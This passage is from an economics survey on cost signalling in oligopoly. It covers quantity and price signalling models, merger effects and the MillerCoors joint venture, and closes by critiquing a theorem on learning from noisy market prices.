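Buyers gain from the extra output in the first period. In the second they lose $5v/36$, where $v$ is the variance of costs, because total output varies less. With $m = 100$ and $k = 1/2$, if the cost gap $d$ is 10, buyers gain 279.7 in the first period and lose 3.5 in the second. If the gap is 40, they gain nothing in the first and lose 55.6 in the second. Buyers gain overall when $d/m$ is below about 0.37. When $d/m$ is between 0.26 and 0.37, publishing market shares therefore benefits buyers and, on average, firms.

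Spector proves that total surplus rises whatever the cost gap. In the first period, output would otherwise be too low, and signalling leads low-cost firms to produce more. In the second period, firms know each other's costs, so production shifts towards whichever firm has lower costs. He also proves that consumer surplus rises if the cost gap is small enough, but has no general result for it.

Spector concludes that competition authorities should be lenient about market-share data where firms compete on quantity. An authority that cares only about buyers would need to know how widely costs vary before following this advice. The model also deliberately leaves out collusion, and it assumes that the market price is uninformative. If the price is informative, firms will already be signalling to some extent without published data, so publication will change less.

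The profit calculations suggest a further test that Spector does not discuss. When costs differ little, market-share data lower the profits of firms that compete. If firms in such an industry voluntarily share the data, they presumably expect some other benefit, and an obvious candidate is help in policing a cartel.

### Costs that keep changing

In Spector's model each firm signals only once, because all firms know each other's costs after the first period. Mester (1992), in *Perpetual Signalling with Imperfectly Correlated Costs*, saw this as a weakness of models of this kind, since behaviour that disappears after one period may not matter much in practice. She therefore let costs change over time while remaining correlated from one period to the next. A firm's output still reveals its current cost exactly, but that cost only imperfectly predicts the next period's, so the firm has to signal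 again.

Mester's model has two firms with differentiated products, linear demand and three periods. Firms signal in the first two periods but not in the last, because there is no future output by their rival left to influence. According to Sweeting, Tao and Yao's *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information* (2018), Mester shows that firms produce more than the output that would maximise their current profit. She also proves that a separating equilibrium exists and is unique, which is difficult when several firms signal at once, but she does not calculate the size of the effects.

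The linear model shows roughly how changing costs affect profits. If a firm's cost is 1 above average today, suppose it will be $\rho$ above average tomorrow, on average. Knowing today's costs then raises tomorrow's profit by only $11\rho^2 v/36$, because firms can predict only part of tomorrow's costs. The temptation to seem efficient falls roughly in proportion to $\rho$, and the output gap needed to counter it falls with $\sqrt\rho$. At $\rho = 0.3$, information is worth 9% of what it would be if costs were permanent, while the required output gap is still about 55% as large. When costs drift, firms therefore gain less from learning and repeatedly lose profit by distorting their output. The distortion disappears if $\rho$ is small enough (below about 0.23 with a cost gap of 10 and $m = 100$), because a firm gains little from seeming efficient when today's costs are a poor guide to tomorrow's.

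Mester had banking in mind as an application. Firms that meet in many markets often charge higher prices, which economists usually attribute to collusion, but banks that met in many markets seemed to compete harder. Mester had argued in 1987 that perpetual signalling through quantities could explain this.

### Why the effect survives with more firms

Strategic effects of this kind usually fade as firms enter a market, because a firm with a small share gains little from softening competition and leaves the effort to others. *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*, by Sweeting and colleagues, finds that signalling through quantities does not follow this pattern.

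In one of their examples, identical products sell at a price of 1 minus 0.01 times total output. Each firm's cost lies between 0.07 and 0.13 and drifts slowly. They solve the game backwards from its last period and look for equilibria in which output reveals cost exactly. Going backwards, strategies have stopped changing from one period to the next by 39 periods before the end, and the table compares outcomes at that point with one-period play. The rises in output are calculated from the average outputs they report, because their own percentages for three or more firms are relative to the two-firm output. The last column is a rough calculation from the same outputs and an average cost of 0.10, since they do not report profits.

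| Number of firms | Fall in average price | Rise in total output | Approximate fall in industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2% | 11.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 12.6% | 30% |
| 4 | 29.9% | 11.6% | 40% |
| 5 | 31.4% | 10.5% | 47% |
| 6 | 31.9% | 9.4% | 53% |

Part of the explanation is that rivals cut their combined output by more when there are more of them. In the linear model, if one firm makes an extra unit, a single rival cuts its output by half a unit. Five rivals, each responding to the firm and to one another, cut theirs by five sixths of a unit in total. But a firm with many rivals also sells less, so it gains less from any rise in price.

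These two forces nearly cancel out. Suppose there are $N$ firms and rivals come to believe that one firm's cost next period will be lower by 1. Their combined output falls by $(N-1)/(N+1)$. The firm sells about $(A-c)/(N+1)$ units, where $c$ is average cost, so the belief is worth

$$\frac{(N-1)(A-c)}{(N+1)^2}$$

to it. If $A - c$ is 90, this is 10.0 with two firms, 11.3 with three, 9.2 with six and 8.4 with seven. Over the same range, a firm's one-period profit falls from 900 to 127. The temptation to overproduce hardly changes, while the profit that overproduction eats into becomes much smaller.

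The effect is also larger in longer games. With two firms, the price is 8.9% lower in the next-to-last period and 17.2% lower once strategies have settled. Signalling tends to widen the gap between the outputs of low-cost and high-cost firms. A firm's output then depends more on what it believes about its rival's cost, so in the period before, each firm has more to gain from appearing efficient.

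Prices can fall noticeably even when the range of possible costs is narrow. In another example with differentiated products, costs lie between 8 and 8.05, a range of about 0.6%, and average prices are 8.6% lower than in one-period play with two firms and 13.9% lower with six. Sweeting and colleagues extend the calculation to seven firms by letting costs take only the two extreme values, and again find a larger percentage fall in price than with two. Under price competition, by contrast, they find that signalling has little effect once there are more than two or three firms.

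In another version of the identical-products example, costs are exactly 0.07 or 0.13, and the price falls by 24.4% with two firms, 39.6% with four and 37.0% with six. The paper gives a probability of 0.65 that a firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next, but this looks like a slip. With two firms, a probability of 0.95 reproduces the reported average output of 62.76 in the next-to-last period. A probability of 0.65 would give an average output of about 60.8 and a price 2% lower than in one-period play, instead of 6.9% lower. The large effects in this version therefore seem to require costs that rarely change.

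These results are all computed examples, and Sweeting and colleagues have not yet fitted the quantity model to data from a real industry. They check at each step that a firm has a unique best response to what its rivals do, but other equilibria may exist, including some in which types partly pool. Separation can also fail when signalling becomes very strong, because high-cost firms would then prefer to produce nothing.

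## Price competition: charging more to look like a high-cost firm

A firm that competes on price wants its rivals to think its costs are high, because they will then charge more. George Mailath modeled this incentive with two firms and two periods in his 1989 article *Simultaneous Signaling in an Oligopoly Model*. Demand is linear, each firm's marginal cost is fixed and known only to that firm, and each firm sees the other's first price before choosing its second. Sweeting and colleagues report his main result, that the equilibrium is unique and first-period prices are higher than they would be if costs were public.

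### An example with two possible costs

Suppose each firm sells $150 - p_i + p_j/2$ units, has a unit cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and gives both periods equal weight. If the firms never learn anything about each other's costs, a low-cost firm charges 100.8, a high-cost firm charges 105.8, and each earns 9,675.7 per period on average.

Suppose each firm sees the other's first-period price. A low-cost firm that charges 100.8 reveals its cost, and in the second period its rival charges 100 or 105.3, depending on the rival's own cost. If the low-cost firm charged 105.8 instead, its rival would mistake it for a high-cost firm and charge 1.3 more in either case, raising the low-cost firm's expected second-period profit by 67.2. Its first-period profit would fall by only 25, the square of the difference between 105.8 and its best price. The prices of 100.8 and 105.8 therefore cannot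 be an equilibrium.

When costs take two values, Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2023), in *Online Appices for "Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information"*, use a rule in the spirit of the intuitive criterion. The low-cost firm charges its best short-run price, and the high-cost firm charges the lowest price that a low-cost firm would be unwilling to copy. In the example, the high price must exceed the low one by $\sqrt{67.2}$, or 8.2. Once each firm allows for its rival's higher average price, the low-cost firm charges 101.4 and the high-cost firm charges 109.6. The high-cost firm's price is 3.2 above its best short-run price, which reduces its profit by 10.2, but it would lose 63.9 in the second period if its rival took it for a low-cost firm.

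Average first-period profit rises by 100.0 to 9,775.7. Each firm gains 105.1 because its rival charges more, and loses 5.1 on average by distorting its own price. Under quantity competition, most of the effect on a firm's profit also came from its rival's behavior, but there the rival produced more, which lowered the firm's profit.

Knowing each other's costs in the second period lowers the firms' average profit by 0.36, as the one-period price formula implies. Learning therefore raises two-period profit by 99.7 compared with never learning, and by 100.4 compared with complete information from the start. Compared with never learning, a low-cost firm gains 74.7 and a high-cost firm gains 124.7.

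The table repeats the calculation for other cost gaps, keeping the low cost at 0.

| Cost gap | First-period gain | Second-period loss | Change over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 0.004 | +67.3 |
| 5 | 103.5 | 0.1 | +103.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 0.4 | +99.7 |
| 20 | 51.7 | 1.4 | +50.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 5.8 | −5.8 |

Under price competition, learning lowers profits only if costs differ by more than about 27. With a gap that large, a low-cost firm would not copy a high-cost firm's undistorted price, so prices are not distorted and the only effect is the small loss from knowing rivals' costs. This pattern is the reverse of the one under quantity competition, where learning raised profits only if costs differed a lot.

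### Mailath's equation for a range of costs

When a firm's cost can lie anywhere in a range, every type has a neighbour with slightly higher costs that it might imitate. Write $\Pi(c, \hat c, p)$ for the total expected profit of a firm that has cost $c$, charges $p$ today, and leaves its rival believing that its cost is $\hat c$. If the firm charges what a slightly less efficient firm would charge, it gains $\partial\Pi/\partial\hat c$ per unit of extra perceived cost and loses $-\partial\Pi/\partial p$ per unit of extra price. No firm wants to imitate its neighbour if the two balance at every cost, which requires

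$$\frac{dp}{dc} = -\,\frac{\partial \Pi/\partial \hat c}{\partial \Pi/\partial p}.$$

This equation gives the slope of the price schedule but not its height. The boundary condition comes from the firm with the lowest possible cost. That firm has no reputation to protect, because its rival already holds the least favourable belief about it, so it charges its best short-run price.

If costs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the slope of the price schedule is $m/(30x)$, where $m$ is the firm's second-period margin, roughly 100, and $x$ is the amount by which its price exceeds its best short-run price. At the lowest cost $x$ is zero, so the schedule starts out vertical. A small increase above the best short-run price barely reduces a firm's profit, so prices have to rise steeply at first to deter imitation. A firm with a cost of 1 charges about 2.3 more than its best short-run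 price, and a firm with a cost of 10 charges about 5 more. With a much wider range of costs, the excess would level off near 7.

Two of Mailath's conditions matter most for what follows. *Belief monotonicity* requires that a firm always gains when its rival thinks the firm's cost is higher. *Single crossing* requires that a high-cost firm is always more willing than a low-cost firm to raise its price to make its rival believe this.

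Single crossing is harder to satisfy than under quantity competition because two effects conflict. A high-cost firm loses less by raising its price, since the customers it drives away were less profitable. For the same reason, it gains less when its rival sends customers back (63.9 in the two-cost example, against 67.2 for a low-cost firm). With linear demand and two periods, the first effect is larger as long as a firm's price exceeds its best short-run price by less than its second-period margin. An excess of 5 is far below a margin of 100, but the excess can become much larger when firms meet many times.

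### How repetition magnifies a five-cent secret

In *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, Sweeting and colleagues compute how large the effect is in games with many periods. Costs change over time, as in Mester's model, so firms signal in every period but the last. In their main example, two firms sell differentiated products, and few customers prefer to buy neither. Each firm's cost lies between \$8.00 and \$8.05. Even within that range it is not very predictable, since a firm at the top has a 32% chance of being in the bottom half next period.

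This small amount of private information makes almost no difference if firms compete once. The average price is \$22.62, the same as under complete information, and news about a rival's past cost changes a firm's price by less than a cent. In a long game with signalling, the average price is about \$24.71. The increase is about forty times the whole range of costs, but less than a tenth of the increase needed to reach \$45.20, the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit.

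Working backwards from the last period shows where the increase comes from. Suppose for the moment that a firm has a cost of \$8.025 in the next-to-last period and its rival does not signal. The firm's best short-run price is \$22.61, but a rival seeing that price would think the firm's cost was almost the lowest possible. If the firm charges \$22.76 instead, it gives up \$0.00070 of profit per potential customer now and gains \$0.00079 in the last period. Both amounts are tiny, but profit barely changes with price near its peak, so the firm can raise its price by 15 cents while giving up only \$0.00070.

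Its rival also signals. Each firm therefore expects the other to charge more, which raises its own best short-run price, and it charges even more than that to look like a high-cost firm. The average price in the next-to-last period is \$22.88.

As under quantity competition, signalling in one period also strengthens the incentive to signal in the period before, because it makes firms respond more to what they believe about each other. Average prices are \$23.37 two periods from the end, \$23.85 three from the end and \$24.55 six from the end, and they level off in earlier periods.

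In a 2021 version of the paper, where the long-run price is \$24.76, Sweeting and colleagues find that the firms' combined profit rises by 14%, from \$14.05 to \$15.96 per potential customer. Buyers lose \$2.05 and total surplus falls by \$0.14, so nearly all of what buyers lose goes to the firms. Prices also become volatile, with a standard deviation of 47 cents, although costs never move by more than five cents.

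### More firms, and mergers

The effect fades quickly as firms are added, unlike the effect of signalling through quantities. When costs are either \$8.00 or \$8.05, signalling raises average prices by 12% with two firms, 1.5% with four and 0.5% with six, according to Sweeting and colleagues' summary in *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*. With more firms, each one leaves more of the signalling to others, and each rival's price depends less on what any one firm is expected to charge.

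A merger reverses this process, so it can raise prices by more than a one-period model would predict. The table gives the price increases that Sweeting and colleagues calculate for mergers that do not reduce costs. The merged firm sells both products at the same price.

| Price increase after the merger | Four firms become three | Three firms become two |
|---|---|---|
| Merged firm, one-period model | 16% | 28% |
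| Merged firm, with signalling | 18% | 38% |
| Other firms, one-period model | 3% | 10% |
| Other firms, with signalling | 5% | 20% |

Competition authorities often ask how much a merger must cut costs to keep prices from rising. When four firms become three, an analyst who knows demand but assumes one-period pricing with complete information would calculate a required saving of \$4.87 per unit. With signalling, the merged firm needs to save \$5.81 to hold its average price steady. When three firms become two, even the analyst's figure of \$10.65 is more than the whole cost of production.

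Firms outside the merger can raise their prices by more than the merging firms do. In one example, two firms that each have 32.5% of sales merge, leaving one rival with 33% and another with 2%. The merger lowers costs by exactly enough that a one-period model would predict no change in prices. With signalling, the merged firm's average price rises by 7.7%, the large rival's by 9.1% and the small rival's by 0.5%. A single large rival responds strongly to the merged firm's signals, whereas two medium-sized rivals would each respond less, relying partly on the other to respond.

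### Where separation breaks down

All these results come from equilibria in which prices reveal costs exactly, and such equilibria do not always exist. If the top of the cost range in the two-firm example is \$8.15 instead of \$8.05, the backward calculation fails nine periods from the end, once average prices have passed \$28. It also fails if the shocks to costs are so small that costs are highly persistent. If the cost range widens to 50 cents and the shocks grow in proportion, the equilibrium still exists and the average price is \$24.88, much as before.

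Strong signalling undermines the conditions it depends on. In the 2021 version, Sweeting and colleagues describe an example with two cost levels in which prices have risen so far that a firm would lower its own price if it learned that its rival's cost was high. Belief monotonicity then fails, because a firm no longer gains from appearing to have high costs. Single crossing can also fail.

The price effects also depend on where lost customers go. In their online appendices, Sweeting and colleagues compare duopolies that would all charge \$16 under complete information but differ in how many lost customers switch to the rival and how many leave the market. Leaving the market is like switching to a competitor whose price never responds to a signal. When more customers leave, the price effects are smaller and a separating equilibrium exists less often. The effects grow as costs become more persistent,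 until a separating equilibrium no longer exists.

Large effects therefore require an unusual combination of very few firms, buyers with no alternatives, and costs that are persistent enough to be worth signalling but not much more persistent than that. Costs probably change slowly in many industries, and for those industries the model often yields no prediction. Firms might pool, or partly pool, but Sweeting and colleagues do not know how to characterise such equilibria.

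### The MillerCoors joint venture

In 2008, the second- and third-largest American brewers, Miller and Coors, combined their US operations in a joint venture. The Department of Justice allowed the venture because it expected large cost savings, for instance from brewing Coors closer to its customers. But domestic beer prices rose by 4–6% relative to imports. Anheuser-Busch, the market leader, was not part of the venture but raised its prices by about as much as the new firm did. One-period competition cannot explain this, because a firm whose costs have not changed should respond to a rival's price increase with a smaller one.

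Sweeting and colleagues fitted a three-firm version of their model to prices from before the venture and used it to predict prices afterwards. They used weekly grocery-store prices of Bud Light, Miller Lite and Coors Light in 45 regional markets from January 2001 to October 2007, leaving out temporary discounts. They fixed demand in advance, with a price elasticity of −3 and 85% of a brand's lost sales going to the other two. They then chose five cost parameters to match six features of the data, including average prices, how widely prices varied, and how each brand's price depended on all three brands' prices a week earlier. In the fitted model, each brewer's costs vary within a range of 62 cents per 12-pack, compared with a price of about \$10.

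For the period after the venture, they assumed that Miller and Coors saved \$1.17 per 12-pack, just enough to keep prices unchanged in a one-period model. With signalling, the price of Bud Light rises by 5.6% and the merged brands' prices by 5.5%, close to the actual increases. Other demand assumptions and price measures give increases between 3.3% and 9.4%.

The result depends on the assumed saving. If the saving is 50 cents larger, prices rise by 4.5% for Bud Light and 2.5% for the merged brands; if it is 50 cents smaller, they rise by 6.5% and 8.3%. The near-equal increases that made the episode puzzling therefore appear only when the saving is close to the assumed value. Miller and Weinberg's separate study of the venture, discussed below, estimated a similar saving.

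Week-to-week price movements also provide evidence of signalling. Before the venture, Bud Light's price tended to be higher the week after its rivals' prices were high, with coefficients of 0.08 on Miller Lite's price and 0.07 on Coors Light's. The signalling model gives 0.08, while a complete-information model gives almost exactly zero. The signalling model also reproduces the skewness of price changes, which Sweeting and colleagues did not use to fit it.

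After the venture, prices became more dispersed and more closely linked across brands. The model reproduces both changes but overstates their size. The interquartile range of Bud Light's price (the spread of the middle half of observations) rose by 2.5 cents in the data and by 16.7 cents in the model.

### Signalling or collusion?

In their 2017 study of the venture, Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg attributed the price increases to collusion. Their method estimates a *conduct parameter*, the weight each brewer gives to its rivals' profits when setting prices. A weight of 0 means ordinary competition, and a weight of 1 means the brewers maximise joint profit. They assumed a weight of 0 before the venture and found a positive weight afterwards, because Anheuser-Busch had raised its prices by more than its own interest seemed to justify.

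Sweeting and colleagues tested the assumption about the earlier period by estimating the weight before and after. In six versions of the test, the weight is 0.20 to 0.34 before and 0.57 to 0.77 after, which fits with the brewers starting to cooperate more. In three versions that also control for yearly conditions in each local market, it is above 0.9 in both periods and does not change. Several of these estimates imply implausibly low production costs, so they are a poor guide to what the brewers were doing.

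The method indicates collusion even where none exists, which is a more serious problem for the collusion account. When Sweeting and colleagues applied it to artificial data from their own signaling model, in which no firm colludes, the estimated weights were typically between 0.3 and 1. A positive weight is therefore consistent with either collusion or signaling.

The weekly price patterns fit signalling better than a simple conduct-parameter model, in which a brand's price cannot depend on its rivals' past prices. But Sweeting and colleagues accept that a richer collusive model could probably fit the data too, and that changes in demand or costs after the 2008 financial crisis may have affected price movements. They claim only that one can explain the price rise without assuming collusion.

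Company documents are ambiguous too. In a later case, the Department of Justice cited an Anheuser-Busch pricing plan that aimed for the "highest level of followership" as evidence of collusive intent. Sweeting and colleagues point out that a firm trying to signal effectively would have the same aim, and that the published parts of the plan contain no threats to punish rivals. Industries in which firms set quantities might provide a clearer test, because signalling makes those firms produce more than they would in one-period competition, while collusion makes them produce less.

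### When firms must pay to learn their own costs

In the models discussed so far, firms know their own costs from the start. In the model of Jeitschko and colleagues, two firms launching new products first buy estimates of their own costs, choosing how accurate the estimates will be, and then compete on price for two periods. Each firm learns its true cost after the first period, but its rival can only infer the firm's original estimate from its first-period price.

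A more accurate estimate helps a firm set its first price but lowers its later profit by revealing more to its rival. Signalling slightly weakens the incentive to buy accuracy further, because better information makes the firm's price vary more. A firm that charges its best short-run price loses almost nothing from small variations. But a signalling firm already charges more than that, so it loses more when its price rises than it gains when its price falls by the same amount.

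The table applies their formulas to the form of demand used earlier. It shows the value of a more accurate estimate as a multiple of the cost variance that the estimate explains. Products are closer substitutes when the coefficient on a rival's price in demand is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

| Value of one firm's estimate to | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, when its price is a signal | 0.217 | 0.123 |
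| The firm, if it had no reason to signal | 0.218 | 0.139 |
| Both firms together, with signalling | 0.234 | 0.203 |
| Firms and buyers together, with signalling | 0.433 | 0.246 |

Signalling itself reduces the incentive to buy information by less than 1% in the first column and by 12% in the second. Each firm also ignores the benefit to its rival, which can better predict the firm's later price. With close substitutes, this is a bigger reason than signalling for firms to buy too little information.

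A trade association could correct this by acquiring the estimates itself and telling each firm only its own estimate. Because it would consider the benefit to both firms, it would acquire more accurate estimates, which would raise industry profit. Buyers would also gain unless the products were almost identical.

The association could instead leave firms to buy their own estimates and circulate them after the first prices are set. The firms would then have no reason to signal. They would buy more information and charge lower first-period prices, so buyers would gain. Jeitschko and colleagues find that profits rise only if costs are uncertain enough for the gain from extra information to outweigh the loss from lower prices.

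That condition looks very hard to meet. Their price schedule is a straight line without a lowest-cost firm to anchor it, so the average distortion is the same however small the uncertainty, as long as firms know something. In the worked example, the average first-period price would be 112.7 under this schedule, compared with 103.3 without signalling, and circulating the estimates would cost each firm about 417 in first-period profit. The extra information would not be worth that much under any spread of costs that kept both firms selling. Firms in such a market would want their association to help them learn their own costs, but not to share the estimates with their rivals.

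## Learning from a noisy market price over a long horizon

In the models of Spector and Mailath, a firm learns its rival's cost by observing the rival's output or price once. Bonatti and colleagues work out firms' behavior and profits when firms see only a noisy market price and so learn slowly.

In the model, $n$ firms sell the same product. Each firm has a fixed marginal cost, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $c$ and variance $v$. The firms adjust their outputs continuously from date 0 to date $T$ and discount profits at rate $r$, so a low $r$ means patient firms. The price at each moment is $A$ minus total output, plus a random demand shock whose size depends on $\sigma$. Firms see the price but not their rivals' outputs.

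### Beliefs about beliefs

A firm's best output depends on what it expects its rivals to produce, which depends on what they believe about costs. Those beliefs are private here because each firm takes its own output into account when it interprets the price, and its rivals can't see that output. Firm 1 therefore has to estimate firm 2's estimate of firm 1's cost, then firm 2's estimate of that estimate, and so on without end. Economists call this problem "forecasting the forecasts of others", after a 1983 paper by Robert Townsend.

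Bonatti and colleagues solve it with an idea that Foster and Viswanathan first used in 1996 to study stock traders. Imagine an outsider who knows the firms' strategies but sees only prices. Write $\hat c$ for the outsider's estimate of the average cost in the industry, and $\gamma$ for the variance of total industry cost given past prices, which starts at $nv$ and falls towards zero. A firm knows only one thing that the outsider doesn't, its own cost (which also determines its past outputs). If all firms use the same linear strategy, firm $i$'s estimate of its rivals' average cost is therefore a weighted average of the public estimate and its own cost:

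$$z\,\hat c + (1-z)\,c_i, \qquad z = \frac{n^2 v}{n(n-1)v + \gamma}.$$

The weight $z$ starts at 1 and rises to $n/(n-1)$, so the weight on the firm's own cost is zero at first and then negative. Suppose there are two firms, the public estimate is 10 throughout, and $v$ is 36. A firm with a cost of 4 initially expects its rival's cost to be 10. When prices have removed half the initial variance, $z$ is 4/3 and the firm's estimate is 12. When the average is known exactly, $z$ is 2 and the estimate is 16. The estimate rises because the firm knows its own low cost pulls the average down, so its rival's cost must be above average.

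At the halfway stage, the firm expects its rival's cost to be 12. It knows that a rival with a cost of 12 would estimate the firm's cost at $\tfrac43 \times 10 - \tfrac13 \times 12$, or about 9.3. The firm can work out every higher layer of belief in the same way, because everyone can calculate $\hat c$ and $z$.

A firm that secretly departs from its strategy must also keep track of what the public estimate would have been had it not done so. If it has overproduced, it knows that the estimate is too low. Its rivals never detect the departure, since demand shocks could have produced any path of prices.

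This solution works only if all the firms observe the same price. *Signaling with Private Monitoring* (Cisternas and Kolb, 2020) studies an informed player whose actions another player observes only through a private signal. The informed player has to infer what the other has concluded, partly from its own past actions. Types that acted differently then expect the other player to hold different beliefs, which changes how much their later actions reveal. Other models avoid the problem by making firms less sophisticated. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), for example, each firm treats its rivals' influence on the price as random noise.

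### The equilibrium strategy

Bonatti and colleagues look for Markov equilibria in which all firms use the same linear strategy. They show that output must then take the form

$$q_i = \alpha\, c_i + \beta\, \hat c + \delta,$$

where the three coefficients change over time. (Here $\delta$ is part of the strategy and has nothing to do with the discount factor.) A firm produces less when its own cost is high, so $\alpha$ is negative, and more when the public estimate of costs is high, so $\beta$ is positive. In equilibrium $\delta = -A(\alpha+\beta)$, so the output that an outsider expects from each firm is $(\delta/A)(A - \hat c)$.

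Two firms whose costs differ by 1 differ in output by $|\alpha|$, which we can call the firms' sensitivity to cost. It also governs the speed of learning:

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = -\frac{\alpha^2\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{\gamma_t} = \frac{1}{nv} + \int_0^t \frac{\alpha_s^2}{\sigma^2}\,ds.$$

With two firms, $v = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the variance starts at 4. It would halve by date 1 if sensitivity stayed at 0.5, and by date 0.25 if sensitivity stayed at 1. Doubling sensitivity makes firms learn four times as fast because costs then move the price more relative to the demand shocks.

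Finding the coefficients is hard because some conditions apply at the start and others at the end. The variance is known at date 0. At date $T$ firms have no future to influence, so they maximise current profit, which determines $\alpha$ and $\beta$ given the remaining variance. But that variance depends on the firms' sensitivity at every earlier date. This is a boundary value problem, which Bonatti and colleagues solve by guessing the final variance, running the equations back to date 0, and adjusting the guess until the variance there equals $nv$.

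The method fails if a coefficient grows without limit on the way back. Bonatti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if

$$\frac{v}{\sigma^2} < \max\left\{\frac{r}{\kappa(n)},\ \frac{1}{3nT}\right\},$$

where $\kappa(n)$ is about 0.32 for two firms, 0.87 for three and 5.31 for ten. In words, firms must be impatient, the horizon short, or costs fairly certain relative to the noise in demand. All of these weaken the incentive to signal. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, and numerical work suggests that equilibria exist somewhat beyond it. The parameters of every chart in the article in fact lie outside the proven range. But some limit is real, because if firms don't discount at all, no equilibrium of this kind exists once the horizon is long enough. Nor is there a proof that the equilibrium is unique, though the computations suggest it.

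### Why sensitivity to cost peaks in the middle

A firm's output has two parts: its best short-run response and an extra amount meant to influence rivals' beliefs. Over time, one part becomes more sensitive to the firm's cost and the other becomes less sensitive.

If firms cared only about current profit, their sensitivity would be

$$\frac{n(n-1)v + \gamma}{n(n-1)v + (n+1)\gamma},$$

which rises from 1/2 at the start to 1 when $\gamma$ reaches zero. These endpoints match the earlier one-period example with costs of 4 and 16, where the gap between the firms' outputs was half the cost difference when costs were private and the whole difference when they were known. As firms learn, a high-cost firm expects its rivals to realise that its costs are high and to expand, so it cuts back further.

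The signalling part shrinks over time. An extra unit of output lowers the public estimate at a rate of $|\alpha|\gamma/(n\sigma^2)$, which declines as $\gamma$ falls, and less time remains to benefit from any change. Low-cost firms signal more than high-cost firms, as in Spector's model, which adds to the sensitivity. Firms also signal their beliefs about rivals' costs. A firm that thinks its rivals' costs are high plans to produce a lot in future, and it overproduces now to make them expect that.

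Sensitivity is the sum of a rising part and a shrinking part, so it can peak partway through the horizon. Bonatti and colleagues prove that it rises at first and, if the horizon is long enough, falls at the end. They also prove that it has a single peak when firms don't discount. They illustrate the two parts with an example of two firms that don't discount, with $\sigma = 1$, $A = 1$, $T = 4.1$ and $v = 2$.

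Peak sensitivity can be above or below 1, the complete-information level. The model's equations imply that sensitivity is above 1 late in a long game only if $r\sigma^2/v$ is less than $(n-1)^2/(n+1)$, which is 1/3 for two firms and 1 for three. If firms are less patient or prices are noisier, signalling is too weak to make up for what firms still don't know.

### Output, prices and where the market ends up

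Part of the extra output is the same for every type of firm and, as with signal jamming, deceives nobody. It keeps $\delta$ above its complete-information level, $A/(n+1)$, until the final date. If $\hat c$ is below $A$, expected output is therefore higher, and the expected price lower, than under complete information in an industry with average cost $\hat c$. Both converge to their complete-information levels by the final date. If firms don't discount, the expected price rises steadily, so a buyer who knew only past prices would always expect to pay more later. Bonatti and colleagues note that prices in Britain's newly deregulated electricity market also started low and rose, a case discussed below.

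One chart follows two firms with costs of 20 and 40 when $A$ is 100, the average cost is 30, $r = 0.4$, $\sigma = 0.75$, $T = 3.46$ and $v = 2$. With complete information, the firms would produce 33.3 and 13.3 units at a price of 53.3. In the chart, the gap between their outputs widens and then narrows. The large difference in costs makes this pattern easy to see, but these costs are very unlikely draws, since each is seven standard deviations from the mean.

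In a long enough game, the firms end up producing what they would produce with complete information, although with three or more firms, none ever learns any single rival's cost. The price depends on total output, and all the firms use the same strategy, so a firm can learn only the sum of the costs from prices. With linear demand and constant marginal costs, it doesn't need to know more. Suppose $A$ is 100 and a firm has a cost of 10. If its two rivals have costs of 4 and 16, they produce 28.5 and 16.5 units, and if both have costs of 10, they produce 22.5 each. The rivals make 45 units in total either way, so the firm's best output is 22.5 in both cases.

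Buyers are better off at every date than under complete information, because expected prices are lower and buyers can adjust their purchases when prices vary.

### When profits exceed the complete-information level

With complete information, each firm would expect to earn

$$\pi^C = \frac{(A-c)^2 + v\,(n^2+n-1)}{(n+1)^2}$$

per unit of time. For two firms this is the formula derived earlier. Bonatti and colleagues prove that expected profit is below $\pi^C$ at both the first and the last date. At the start firms know only their own costs and are also overproducing. At the end they no longer overproduce, but they still don't know the average cost exactly.

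In between, the firms' high sensitivity to cost can help them. The firms with costs of 4 and 16 make 36 and 24 units when costs are known. If their sensitivity were 1.1 instead of 1, they would make 36.6 and 23.4. Total output and the price would be the same, but the industry would save 7.2 because the firm whose unit cost is 12 lower would make 0.6 more of the units. If each firm also made just 0.12 extra units, the lower price would cancel this saving. If each made one extra unit, the industry would lose 64, compared with the 7.2 saved.

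Overproduction costs firms less when the average margin is small, and better allocation is worth more when costs vary a lot. Bonatti and colleagues therefore look for gains where the average cost $c$ is close to the demand intercept $A$. They also require

$$\kappa(n) < \frac{r\sigma^2}{v} < \frac{n(n^3-3n+2)}{(n+1)^3}.$$

The lower limit guarantees that an equilibrium exists for any horizon, and the upper limit makes firms patient enough to signal strongly. They conclude that when both limits are met, there are arbitrarily long games in which expected discounted profits from some intermediate date to the end are higher than with complete information. Total surplus over the same period is also higher. They show that the range between the limits is non-empty for three to ten firms, but it is empty for two.

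This theorem appears to be wrong for the range it covers. The last step of the proof seems to omit a direct loss from the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the average cost is 1 higher than the public estimate. Each firm thinks its own cost is unusual and expects its rivals to produce more than they do, so late in the game each cuts output by about 1. With complete information and three firms, each would cut output by only 1/4. The firms therefore sell least when margins are highest.

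This loss is much larger than the gain from better allocation. Take three firms, $c = A$ and $r\sigma^2/v = 0.9$, which is inside the range. Late in a long game, expanding the article's own equations for small $\gamma$ gives three effects on a firm's expected profit relative to $\pi^C$. Better allocation adds $0.037\gamma$, overproduction takes away $0.006\gamma$, and the remaining uncertainty takes away $0.229\gamma$. Repeating the calculation for any number of firms shows that late profits exceed $\pi^C$ only if

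$$\frac{r\sigma^2}{v} < \frac{(n-1)^2(n^2+3n+3)}{(n+1)^2(2n+3)}.$$

The table compares this limit with the two in the theorem.

| Number of firms | Theorem's lower limit on $r\sigma^2/v$ | Theorem's upper limit | Recalculated upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.59 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 7.30 | 3.87 |

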